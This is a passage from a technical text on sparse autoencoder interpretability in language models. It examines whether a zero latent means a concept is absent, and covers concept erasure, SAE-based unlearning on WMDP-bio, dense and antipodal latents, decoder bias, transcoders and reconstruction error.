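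The effects of these latents on the model's output are more orderly than their meanings. Wieciech and colleagues set 146 of the latents to values that they take in ordinary text, and compared how the strongest positive and strongest negative values changed the next-token predictions. The average score was 0.83, where 1 means that the two changes were exactly opposite. Random directions with edits of the same length scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way disturbed the predictions similarly. The latents' effects also changed fairly steadily from the most negative value to the most positive, so for the model's output, zero was one setting in the middle of a range, and moving below it had further effects.

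### Where the neutral point lies

Even if an axis has a neutral point, it need not be where the activation's projection onto the axis is zero. Suppose the projection onto a gender direction d of length 1 is 7 in texts about women and 3 in texts about men, and later layers treat 5 as neutral. One common way to remove a concept is to subtract the projection:

x − (d · x) d.

Every text then has a projection of 0, so a classifier trained on the edited activations couldn't separate the two groups along d. But the later layers were trained before the edit, and they respond to a projection of 0 as more male than the projection of any text about a man.

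Affine concept erasure avoids this by adding a constant. The best-known version is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. If the activations vary equally in all directions and have mean μ, it reduces to

x − (d · x − d · μ) d,

which moves the projection to its average. With equal numbers of texts about women and men, that is 5. The general formula also accounts for correlations between directions. It ensures that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than by a constant guess, and it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations that achieves this.

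The mean isn't necessarily neutral either. If 90% of the texts were about men, the mean would be 3.4, and LEACE would make every text look slightly less male than a typical text about a man. Like mean ablation, LEACE depends on the reference set.

A dictionary can also place zero in different positions along the same axis. In the balanced example, both of these dictionaries reconstruct the projection perfectly:

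| | Decoder bias along d | "Woman" latent on women | "Man" latent on men | Projection after zero-ablating the "woman" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| One latent | 3 | 4 | none | 3 |

Zero ablation makes a text about a woman look neutral if the dictionary has two latents, but like a text about a man if it has one. Both dictionaries have an average L1 of 2, but the mean L0 is 1 with two latents and 0.5 with one, so a limit on active latents favours the one-latent dictionary. If most texts mentioned no one's gender and had a projection of 5, the two-latent dictionary would be sparser. Whether zero means neutral or the opposite pole therefore depends on what is common in the training data.

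Reconstruction alone doesn't fix the zero of a signed latent either. Swapping on and off moves the zero of an ordinary latent, but reversing a signed latent's sign and direction leaves its zero where it was. Shifting the latent does move its zero, because replacing u with u − c and adding c d to the decoder bias makes u = c the new zero without changing the reconstruction. For one direction on its own, the L1 penalty is lowest when c is the median of u, while LEACE uses the mean. Later layers might not treat either value as neutral. The gate in the sign-aware gated SAE can also move the range where the latent is zero. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and both thresholds at 2, that range is t between −2.5 and 1.5, which isn't centred on the decoder bias.

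### When zero ablation fails to remove knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to use latents for unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of one subject while leaving the rest intact. They concluded that setting latents to zero (zero ablation) is ineffective and that latents need to be set to negative values. If zero meant that a latent's concept was absent, zero ablation should have made the model behave as if it lacked the concept.

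They tested on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B-it. They clamped a chosen latent to a fixed value whenever it was active and left it at zero otherwise.

One latent in layer 9 of that model fires on text about natural selection and adaptation, with values up to about 11. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, clamping the latent to 0 left the probability of the correct answer, A, above 99%, and clamping it to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15 the probability began to fall, and at around −20 the model gave more than 99% to a wrong answer, C. The loss on ordinary web text hardly rose over this range, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't drop even at −30.

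Farrell and colleagues show direct evidence against zero ablation only for this one latent on one question, so their general conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Zero ablation worked in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where it stopped a classifier from relying on gender, although the researchers ablated a group of latents rather than just one.

Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in Gemma-2-2B-it. They compared the results with RMU, a method that fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. For similar amounts of unlearning, clamping lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less.

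Later researchers improved the trade-off by changing when to clamp. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) first measured the share of a text's tokens on which any of the chosen latents was active. If this share was unusually high, they set all of these latents to −c on every token; otherwise they changed nothing. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested two variants on Gemma-2-2B. "Clamp Prime" clamps a latent only if it is at least slightly above zero. "Refusal Clamp" clamps a different latent when a biology latent fires, one that an automatic description links to refusing requests.

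| Study | Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues | Farrell's clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| | Clamping flagged texts | 29.6% | 99.3% |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| | Clamp Prime (−300) | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| | Refusal Clamp (−500) | 27.2% | 53.5% |

The two studies' figures aren't comparable, because Muhamed and colleagues count only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order. Random guessing would score 25% in both. Clamping isn't a form of removal, even though it can bring a model close to guessing on these questions. When Muhamed and colleagues clamp a latent on a token where it was already zero, the edit removes nothing and only adds −c d.

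### Removal or an opposing signal

The result from Farrell and colleagues raises two questions: why zero failed, and why a large negative value worked.

Setting the latent to zero may have failed to remove the concept because the model also represented it elsewhere, in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Suppose the activation extends 12 units along a biology direction, and the chosen latent supplies 4 of them. Zeroing the latent leaves 8, which may be enough for the model to answer. Clamping it to −8 would cancel the rest, so removing the concept would require a negative value. Of the possible explanations, this one most weakens the view that zero means absence, because most of the concept could remain when the latent is at zero. Absorption is one way this could happen.

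Alternatively, the model may not have needed this latent to answer the question. The latent fires mainly on the correct option, which mentions selective pressure, but the model may favor that option for reasons other than knowledge of natural selection. If so, we can learn little from the failed ablation about what a value of zero means for this latent.

The negative value may do more than cancel what is left. Clamping the latent to −20 subtracts up to about 31 units of its direction, while zero ablation subtracts at most 11. If the model uses both sides of that direction, the clamp adds an opposing signal, much as lowering u from 5 to −6 changes boiling soup into frozen soup. The model's near-certainty about C fits this explanation better than ignorance, which should spread the probability over several options. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a damaged model can also be certain for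 no good reason. After RMU, for example, Gemma-2B-it chose option A on 62% of questions.

If opposition explains the effect, zero could still be the neutral state, and negative clamping would be the wrong way to test that. The same is true if clamping just disrupts the model by adding too large a vector. Farrell and colleagues tested for disruption by clamping a random latent whenever a chosen one fired. In Gemma-2-2B-it, random latents worked much less well than the chosen ones, so the direction mattered. In Gemma-2B-it, the model in the bat example, they worked about as well.

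Refusal Clamp is further evidence for disruption. It brought accuracy closest to guessing, even though it leaves the biology latents at their original values. If a negative value produced the opposite of a latent's concept, clamping the refusal latent should have made the model more willing to answer, with no obvious effect on its knowledge of biology.

A latent's own value doesn't show whether the latent was removed or the activation was pushed strongly in the opposite direction. In the toy dictionary with ReLU, zero-ablating latent 1 turned the activation (3, 1) into (0.5, 1). Clamping it to −20 gives (−19.5, 1). If we encode these edited activations again, latent 1 has a score of 0 after the ablation and −20 after the clamping, so its value is zero in both cases. Only latent 3, whose direction is partly opposite to latent 1's, has a different value in each case, 0 after the ablation and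 12 after the clamping.

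## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Nearly all latents satisfy premise 1 of the argument for zero, that a latent is zero on most inputs. But most dictionaries also contain a few latents that are active on 10%, 30% or even 50% of tokens. These are called dense latents, and the usual cutoff is 10% of tokens.

The statistical case for zero weakens gradually as density rises. Take a latent that is always either 0 or 8, with a decoder direction of length 1:

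| Density | Tokens at zero | Mean value | Average squared change from zero ablation | Average squared change from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 90% | 10% | 7.2 | 57.6 | 5.8 |

When a latent fires on 10% of tokens, zero and the mean are still nearly equivalent baselines for ablation. Above 50%, the latent is active more often than it is zero. At 90%, zero ablation changes the activations ten times as much as mean ablation does, and it sets the latent on every token to a value it normally has on only one token in ten.

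Premise 1 fails once a latent fires on 50% of tokens, because its median activation is then no longer zero. Zero may still be the most common single value, since the positive values vary. Premise 1 holds for a latent that fires on 12% of tokens, even though that latent counts as dense.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents in detail in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Their figures for one dictionary of about 16,000 latents imply that between 100 and 125 of them, less than 1%, are dense. Each of these fires on more than 10% of tokens, so together they make up at least ten of the latents active on an average token. If the mean L0 were 60, that would be at least a sixth of the active latents.

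### Often strong, or weak almost everywhere

Density counts any positive value, however small, so it can't distinguish a latent that is often strongly active from one that is weakly active almost everywhere. Here are two made-up latents with the same density:

| | Often strong | Mostly weak |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 8 on 60% of tokens, 0 on 40% | 8 on 1%, 0.2 on 59%, 0 on 40% |
| Density | 60% | 60% |
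| Density, counting only values above 1 | 60% | 1% |
| Average squared change from zero ablation | 38.4 | 0.66 |

The mostly weak latent is close to zero on 99% of tokens, although zero isn't the most common value of either latent. Setting the mostly weak latent to zero changes the activations about as little as zeroing a rare latent would. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 would turn it into a rare latent and leave the other one unchanged.

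Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, examined the densest latents in several TopK dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The two densest were the same in every dictionary. One is active on about 40% of tokens, and its activation rises towards the end of the text. The other is active on about 35%, and its activation rises towards the beginning.

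The third densest latent is active on about 30% of tokens. It responds most strongly to the first token of the text, where its value is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. The texts were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up 1.6% of the data, and about 95% of the tokens that activate the latent must come later in the text. Its values on those tokens are much smaller, and the researchers could find no pattern in them. They suspect interference, where other content in the activation happens to overlap slightly with the first-token direction.

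### Retraining without the dense directions

Dense latents might be an artifact of the training procedure. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

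The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer didn't remove dense latents, since their number settled early and stayed stable.

The test is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, because if training produced them regardless of the data, new ones should have formed in the remaining directions. But the control matches only the number of latents removed, not how much the activations vary along those latents' directions. Training might still produce dense latents in any direction where the activations vary a lot, whether or not the network uses that direction.

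The test is also stronger evidence for the subspace than for the individual latents. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may be mixtures of the directions the model uses.

### Pairs of opposite latents

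Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, in which both the encoder rows and the decoder directions are nearly opposite. To measure this, Sun and colleagues give each latent i the score

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)],

where e is a latent's encoder row and d its decoder direction. If the best match for a latent has cosines of −0.96 and −0.97, the score is 0.93. Two almost identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked the cosines and found that the highest scores all came from opposite pairs.

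The score rises strongly with density. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also appeared in a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 and in dictionaries for two layers of Gemma 2 2B, one TopK and one JumpReLU.

Such a pair splits one signed quantity into two latents, and density determines how much this matters for reading a zero. Suppose two paired latents have densities p and q and are never active together. When the one with density p is at zero, the other is active with probability

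q / (1 − p).

Suppose two latents point in opposite directions and never fire on the same token. If each fires on 1% of tokens, the other latent is active on about 1% of one latent's zeros, so a zero nearly always means that neither is active. That share rises to 11% when each fires on 10% of tokens, 43% at 30% and 82% at 45%. For a very dense pair, then, a zero on one latent usually means that the activation points the other way.

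Gao and colleagues also found opposite latents among the densest but considered them a failure of optimisation. They suspect that the less dense latent, which they could never interpret, cancels spurious activity in the denser one. This would require both latents to be active on the same token. The workshop paper reports that most very dense latents have an opposite partner that is never active on the same token. This favours the explanation that the two latents split a signed quantity, which requires them to be active on different tokens, although Gao and colleagues' dictionaries may behave differently.

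Transcoders seem to lack these antipodal pairs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson looked at the ten densest latents of the 30-million-latent transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had plausible interpretations for six, including latents for commas and newlines, but found no antipodal pairs. Even a latent for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and a latent for places where it could end had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They point out that a transcoder latent is a step in a computation, so a signed quantity in the activations need not correspond to two steps with opposite effects.

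### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using public JumpReLU dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer.

| Class | Test | Where or how many |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mainly before layer 10, text throughout |
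| Context-binding | When steering changes the topic of the model's output, it does so in the intended direction over 75% of the time | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder row lies in the ten directions that least affect the next-token scores | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
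| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction along which activations vary most | One antipodal pair, in many layers |

These classes cover less than half of all dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy combinations of rarer concepts.

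It is unclear what "absent" would mean for position latents, because every token has a position. For example, a quantity u might rise evenly from −5 at the start of every text to 5 at the end, with a latent equal to u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The latent is zero in the first half of a text, where the token's position is early rather than missing. We could say that its concept is "late in the text", which is absent there, but a token still has no default state without a position.

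None of the usual baselines removes position either. Zero ablation makes every late token look like one in the middle of the text. The latent's mean is 1.25, so mean ablation makes tokens near the end look like tokens five-eighths of the way through. Ablating to a separate mean for each position changes nothing, because the latent has the same value at a given position in every text.

Sun and colleagues tested for position by measuring how far the activation extends along each latent's decoder direction, rather than using the latent's own value. They did this because the direction might carry the position even where the latent is below its threshold.

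Context-binding latents pose a problem for the word "one" in premise 2. A pair of latents at layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. To test whether the model uses such pairs, the researchers removed both latents' directions, added one of them back at twice its earlier strength, and let the model continue the text. A second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

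For the pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These pairs may therefore track which topic is current, whatever the topics are, though the researchers can't exclude an abstract concept that is hard to describe. If the pairs do track the current topic, a zero could rule out one topic within a text but wouldn't rule out any particular topic across texts.

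Some nullspace latents seem to regulate how certain the model's predictions are. Before predicting a token, the model rescales its final activation to a standard size. A large component in a direction that hardly affects the scores therefore shrinks the other components, which brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Removing one such component made the predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller with the scaling held fixed.

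For this experiment, Sun and colleagues set the activation's value along the latent's direction to that of the decoder bias. Unlike zeroing one latent, this also removes the contribution of its opposite partner. This seems better here because the model needs some level of certainty on every token, and zeroing one latent would limit that level from only one side.

Reading a zero as "absent" makes more sense for the other classes. The alphabet latents listed in the paper each affect next tokens that start with a certain letter. Their densities are at most 16%, so they are still zero on most tokens. A meaningful-word latent can be zero because the token is a word like "the", although one could equally say that the concept is "function word" and that it is present there.

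### Do cutoffs remove noise or signal?

The first-token latent in GPT-2 is easy to interpret at high values but not low ones. Gao and colleagues found the same for a latent that is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations are on repetitive text such as lists of dates, but randomly sampled activations usually look unrelated to repetition.

They also compared TopK and ReLU dictionaries using simple text patterns that predict when a latent fires. The patterns accounted for over 1.5 times as large a share of latent activity in TopK dictionaries as in ReLU ones, with only slightly more false alarms. This suggests that TopK removes weak activations that don't fit a latent's main pattern. However, the comparison only used patterns in nearby words, so a weak response to something more abstract would also count as noise.

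Gao and colleagues think the same TopK cutoff probably stops the two position latents from being active at lower values. A token slightly after the middle of a text has as definite a position as one at the end, but TopK can set a weak position latent to zero when other latents have higher scores.

A further experiment suggests that scores just below the cutoff carry information. After training with one value of k, the researchers let more latents through, and reconstruction improved at first but became much worse with more. The decline could mean that lower scores are mostly noise, but they also consider it a kind of overfitting, since the decoder has only learned to work with k latents. The decline disappeared when they trained with several values of k together.

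### Are latents rarely exactly zero?

Khoriaty and colleagues say they set a slightly higher threshold in Clamp Prime because latents are rarely exactly zero. If they were right, most latents would normally be weakly active, and premise 1 would be false for them.

As evidence, Khoriaty and colleagues state that at most 19% of the latents ever reached zero over the whole dataset. Taken literally, this means that at least 81% of them, over 13,000 latents, were active on every token. That can't be right for a sparse dictionary, and theirs came from *Gemma Scope* (2024), whose training penalises the number of active latents and whose JumpReLU cutoff produces exact zeros. Sun and colleagues used dictionaries of the same size from the same collection and found only about a hundred latents active on at least 10% of tokens at layer 25. They found a smaller share in the middle layers, which include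 layer 7, the one Khoriaty and colleagues used.

The paper also contradicts itself, because its discussion describes the same figure as showing how rarely a latent is "exactly non-zero". The researchers may have swapped "zero" and "non-zero", since only a small share of latents might ever fire on a narrow set of texts. Or they may have looked at the scores before the cutoff, which are almost never exactly zero. In either case, the remark isn't evidence of widespread weak activity. The success of their clamping method isn't evidence of it either, because raising the condition from 0 to 0.05 changes nothing for a latent whose JumpReLU threshold is already above 0.05.

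### Penalising frequent latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that a penalty on L0 does little to prevent dense latents. The penalty depends only on the sum of the densities, so two latents with densities of 25% incur the same penalty as one with 49% and one with 1%. As long as a dense latent helps with reconstruction, the penalty does not favour spreading its activity over several latents.

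They therefore added a term that grows with the square of the density, which makes the penalty proportional to

Σ (p_i + p_i² / p_0).

Here p_i is the density of latent i, and the constant p_0 is the density at which the new term equals the old one. With p_0 = 10%, the new term raises the penalty on a latent with a density of 1% from 0.01 to 0.011, and on a latent with a density of 50% from 0.5 to 3.

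The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents in dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, and reconstruction was only slightly worse at the same L0. Average interpretability across latents showed no clear pattern. A few uninterpretable latents that are always active barely affect this average, so the researchers also weighted each latent by how often it fires. With this weighting, the new penalty usually did better than the standard one.

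They are unsure whether this is progress. Dense latents may represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet, and the new penalty may just divide them into rarer latents that are equally hard to interpret. It could do this because dividing a latent with a density of 50% into five with 10% each reduces the new penalty from 3 to 1, while the L0 penalty stays at 0.5.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a frequency penalty to stop dense latents from forming when they trained *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers Qwen3 models, still uses the plain L0 penalty. A difference in the number of dense latents between the two collections could therefore come from the penalty and not from the models.

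The Gemma 3 dictionaries also use a version of the Matryoshka design, which instead encourages latents that fire often. A LessWrong post, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, recommends the design because it should be better at finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech, which absorption breaks up in standard SAEs.

### Choosing a baseline for dense latents

The results on retraining, steering and certainty make it unlikely that all dense latents are training faults, and ignoring them would mean ignoring information that the model uses on most tokens. Training does affect how many there are, however. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had more latents above 10% density than gated dictionaries, and the share of such latents fell almost to zero in the sparsest dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768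 coordinates, learned many dense and less interpretable latents when k was 512.

Another response is to use the mean as the baseline. This makes the edit smaller, but it can go wrong when applied to only one latent of an antipodal pair. In the position example, suppose a second latent covers the negative values of u. On a token with u = −4, the "late" latent is 0 and the "early" latent is 4. Mean-ablating only the "late" latent raises it to 1.25 and moves u to −2.75, which weakens the signal that the token is early. Mean-ablating both latents moves u to 0, its average over the text. A mean baseline therefore makes more sense for the pair than for either latent alone, though it still replaces the token's position with an average one.

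The distinction between default and deviant values is best treated as applying to only part of a dictionary. Zero is a latent's usual state only if its density is below 50%, but a latent can meet that condition and still have no state in which its concept is absent. Gao and colleagues' position latents, with densities of 40% and 35%, are examples. Before zeroing a dense latent, an experimenter should check how strong its typical activations are and whether it has an opposite partner. If it does, the experimenter should edit the two latents together and must say which position, topic or level of certainty the edit is meant to produce.

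## What remains when every latent is zero

Suppose an experimenter sets every latent to zero at once. If zero always meant that a concept is absent, this should produce an activation with no concepts in it. What it actually produces depends on the decoder bias and the reconstruction error, which no latent controls. The activation is

x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b_dec + ε(x),

so removing all the latents leaves b_dec + ε(x) if the experimenter keeps the error, and b_dec if not. Without the error, the result is the zero vector only if the bias is zero. With it, the result depends on the token, and would be zero only if the error happened to cancel the bias.

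Setting every latent to its mean gives the average reconstruction instead, because the decoder only scales and adds. The table shows each case for the toy dictionary with ReLU, using (3, 1) and a new activation, (−2, 1), as the reference set. The latents are (2.5, 0.5, 0) for (3, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1.5) for (−2, 1), so their means are (1.25, 0.5, 0.75).

| | x = (3, 1) | x = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (2.7, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.8) |
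| Error | (0.3, 0.4) | (−1.3, −0.8) |
| All latents zero, error dropped | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| All latents zero, error kept | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1.1, −0.7) |
| All latents at their means, error dropped | (1, 1.2) | (1, 1.2) |
| All latents at their means, error kept | (1.3, 1.6) | (−0.3, 0.4) |

If the experimenter also sets the error to its mean, the result is the average activation, here (0.5, 1). Marks and colleagues use this as the empty circuit, the zero point of their score, with a separate average for each position. The average activation is the same however a dictionary divides it into latents and error, whereas the all-zero state depends on the dictionary's bias.

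It is very unusual for all latents to be zero at once, even though nearly every latent is usually zero. A TopK dictionary with k = 32, for example, normally has 32 active latents on every token.

### The decoder bias as a reference point

Researchers often start training with the decoder bias at a central point of the data, such as the mean or the geometric median (the point with the smallest average distance to the activations). Many encoders also subtract this bias from the activation before computing the scores:

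f(x) = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc).

If x equals b_dec, each latent's score is its encoder bias. With ReLU and encoder biases of zero or below, every latent is then zero, and the decoder outputs b_dec, which equals x. So at the start of training, the autoencoder reconstructs a token at the centre of the data with no active latents, and the latents describe how other tokens differ from it.

This design gives the all-zero state a sensible meaning, but only because someone chose a default activation. The earlier attempt to find an inertial default for latents needed such an activation. The central point also may not be typical. If half of all activations were at (−5, 0) and half at (5, 0), their mean would be (0, 0), where no activations lie.

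Training can also move the bias away from the centre. With the encoder held fixed, the average squared error is lowest when the average error is zero, which requires

b_dec = E[x] − (E[f_1] d_1 + E[f_2] d_2 + …).

The best bias is therefore the average activation minus what the latents contribute on average. For the two activations in the table, the latents contribute (0.8, 1.1) on average, so the best bias is (−0.3, −0.1), while the average activation is (0.5, 1). Setting every latent to its mean would then reproduce the average activation, but setting every latent to zero would not. (If the encoder also uses b_dec, this condition need not hold exactly.)

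Some dictionaries have no decoder bias. In the formula that Ameisen and colleagues give for their cross-layer transcoder, the output is only a sum over latents, so it is the zero vector when all of them are zero. A transcoder's output stands in for what an MLP adds to the residual stream, so a zero output represents an MLP that adds nothing. This doesn't show that a working MLP ever adds nothing, or that later layers would work normally if it did.

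### Transcoders with a skip connection

Some transcoders include a linear skip connection, a matrix that carries the input directly to the output without going through the latents:

output = W_dec f(x) + W_skip x + b_dec.

With every latent at zero, the output is W_skip x + b_dec. Suppose W_skip halves its input and the bias is (0.2, 0.1), as before. The output is then (1.7, 0.6) for an input of (3, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6) for an input of (−2, 1). Setting all latents to their means adds the same vector to both outputs, so the output still varies with the input.

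Zeroing every latent in a transcoder with a skip connection removes only the part of its computation that the skip connection doesn't handle. The skip connection has no threshold below which it stays off. If a concept can reach the output through a linear map, a latent for it would do little to reduce the training loss, so the transcoder may not learn one. In that case, no pattern of zeros would show that the concept is absent.

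### Why the error has no default value

A latent is zero on most tokens, but the error has no default vector, and usually all of its coordinates are nonzero.

Training the bias pushes the average error toward zero, so the average can be close to zero even when most individual errors are not. Similarly, winds from opposite directions can give a weather station an average wind velocity near zero even if the air there is rarely still.

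We can't use Hitchcock's principle, that a variable is at its default when everything feeding into it is, to determine the error's default. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't represent anything that feeds into them. Zero is a default for the error only in the stipulated sense that the training loss rewards it. A zero error means that the dictionary's reconstruction is perfect, but it doesn't show which concepts the text contains.

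The errors are also sizeable. Marks and colleagues report that they account for 1% to 15% of the variance of Pythia-70M's activations. Because variance is a squared length, an error with 4% of the variance is about a fifth as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean. Li and Subramani used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents per layer, choosing those with a mean L0 closest to 100. On their task prompts, the unexplained share of variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

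### What happens without the error

The error's share of variance doesn't measure how much the model uses the error. For the verb-agreement circuits, Marks and colleagues compared versions with all error terms, none, and only those of the residual stream. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing only the MLP and attention output errors was less disruptive.

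The difference between sites makes sense because an MLP or attention output is one addition to the residual stream, while the residual stream at a given layer contains nearly everything that later layers can use about a token. If a residual-stream dictionary misses some of that information and its error is removed, later layers lose the information unless attention can retrieve it from another token.

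However, this doesn't show that the errors contain the subject's number. They might contain something the model needs for any prediction, or early stages of a computation whose result appears in latents at later layers. Marks and colleagues also found that ablating only a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the models' performance, even with all the errors left in place, which suggests that the errors weren't enough for the task. If the errors had held a usable copy of the subject's number, the models should have kept some of their ability.

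*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a LessWrong post, explains why researchers keep the errors despite this ambiguity. Each SAE inserted into a model adds a little error, and with many SAEs the errors accumulate until they nearly destroy the model's performance. Adding each SAE's error back to its output makes the output equal to the input, so the errors no longer accumulate. However, information can then pass through without any latent representing it.

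The post points out that error terms also weaken the incentive to use a good dictionary. Without them, a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit of the same size, but when they are included, they make up for whatever a worse SAE fails to reconstruct. In the extreme case, a dictionary whose latents never fire has an error of x − b_dec on every token, and the model's output is unchanged as long as the error term is kept.

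Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the output of a cross-layer transcoder and dropped the errors, to test how much their transcoders capture on their own. With 10 million latents, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text. In their attribution graph for one deliberately garbled prompt, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the important latents later on.

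### Are error directions special?

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that dropping the error, by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He called these errors pathological. The distance moved therefore does not explain the effect by itself.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argue in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random directions were a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and uniformly random directions don't reflect this. They instead used the difference between two activations from other tokens, or between two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They applied these edits to GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens and measured the change in next-token probabilities.

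With these baselines, the errors mostly no longer looked pathological. At layer 6, replacing the activation with its reconstruction had almost the same effect as moving it the same distance in one of the more realistic directions. The match was worse at some other layers. For ordinary SAEs, the errors of sparser dictionaries also had a larger effect at the same length, so lowering L0 may increase the effect of each unit of error as well as the error's length.

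The model is about as sensitive to the error as to ordinary differences between tokens, which counts against treating the error as harmless noise. This sensitivity doesn't show that the error contains identifiable concepts, because a direction can affect the model's output without corresponding to anything a person could name.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the errors of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error ε(x) on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

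Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that a linear map can predict from the activation x linear error, and the rest nonlinear error. One simple source of linear error would be a concept with no latent. If x extends p units along a direction the dictionary never learned, the error contains those p units, and p is a linear function of x. Another source would be reconstructions that are always too short. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but the linear error points in a rather different direction from x (a cosine of about 0.5), so shrinkage isn't the main explanation.

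A latent's threshold could cause some nonlinear error. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 3 and its score equals how far the activation extends along its direction. At 2 units, the latent is zero and all 2 units go into the error. At 4 units, the latent is on and the error along that direction is zero. A linear function of the activation predicts this error poorly. If this happens often, part of the nonlinear error comes from latents that are zero even though their directions are present.

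Some of the evidence fits this explanation. As L0 rises, fewer latents miss the cutoff, and the nonlinear error falls as a share of the activation's variance. But a more powerful encoder, which searches for a better set of active latents on each token, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. This is only limited evidence against the explanation, because the search had to keep the same number of active latents, so it could include a missed latent only by leaving out another.

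Engels and colleagues also trained one new SAE on the linear part of a dictionary's error and another on the nonlinear part. The linear-part SAE left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. They conclude that the nonlinear error contains fewer concepts that a dictionary could still learn. But the differences are modest, and both SAEs left most of the variance unexplained.

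When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than its size would suggest.

### How a concept can outlast its latent

In the toy dictionary with ReLU, zeroing latent 1 on (3, 1) while keeping the error leaves (0.5, 1). The decoder bias contributes 0.2 of the 0.5 that remains along the latent's direction, and the error contributes the other 0.3. The later layers can still detect the concept if they respond to any amount above 0.2.

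The same can happen when the latent was never on. In the earlier example of the French contract, TopK had already set the French latent to zero, and all of the French direction was in the error.

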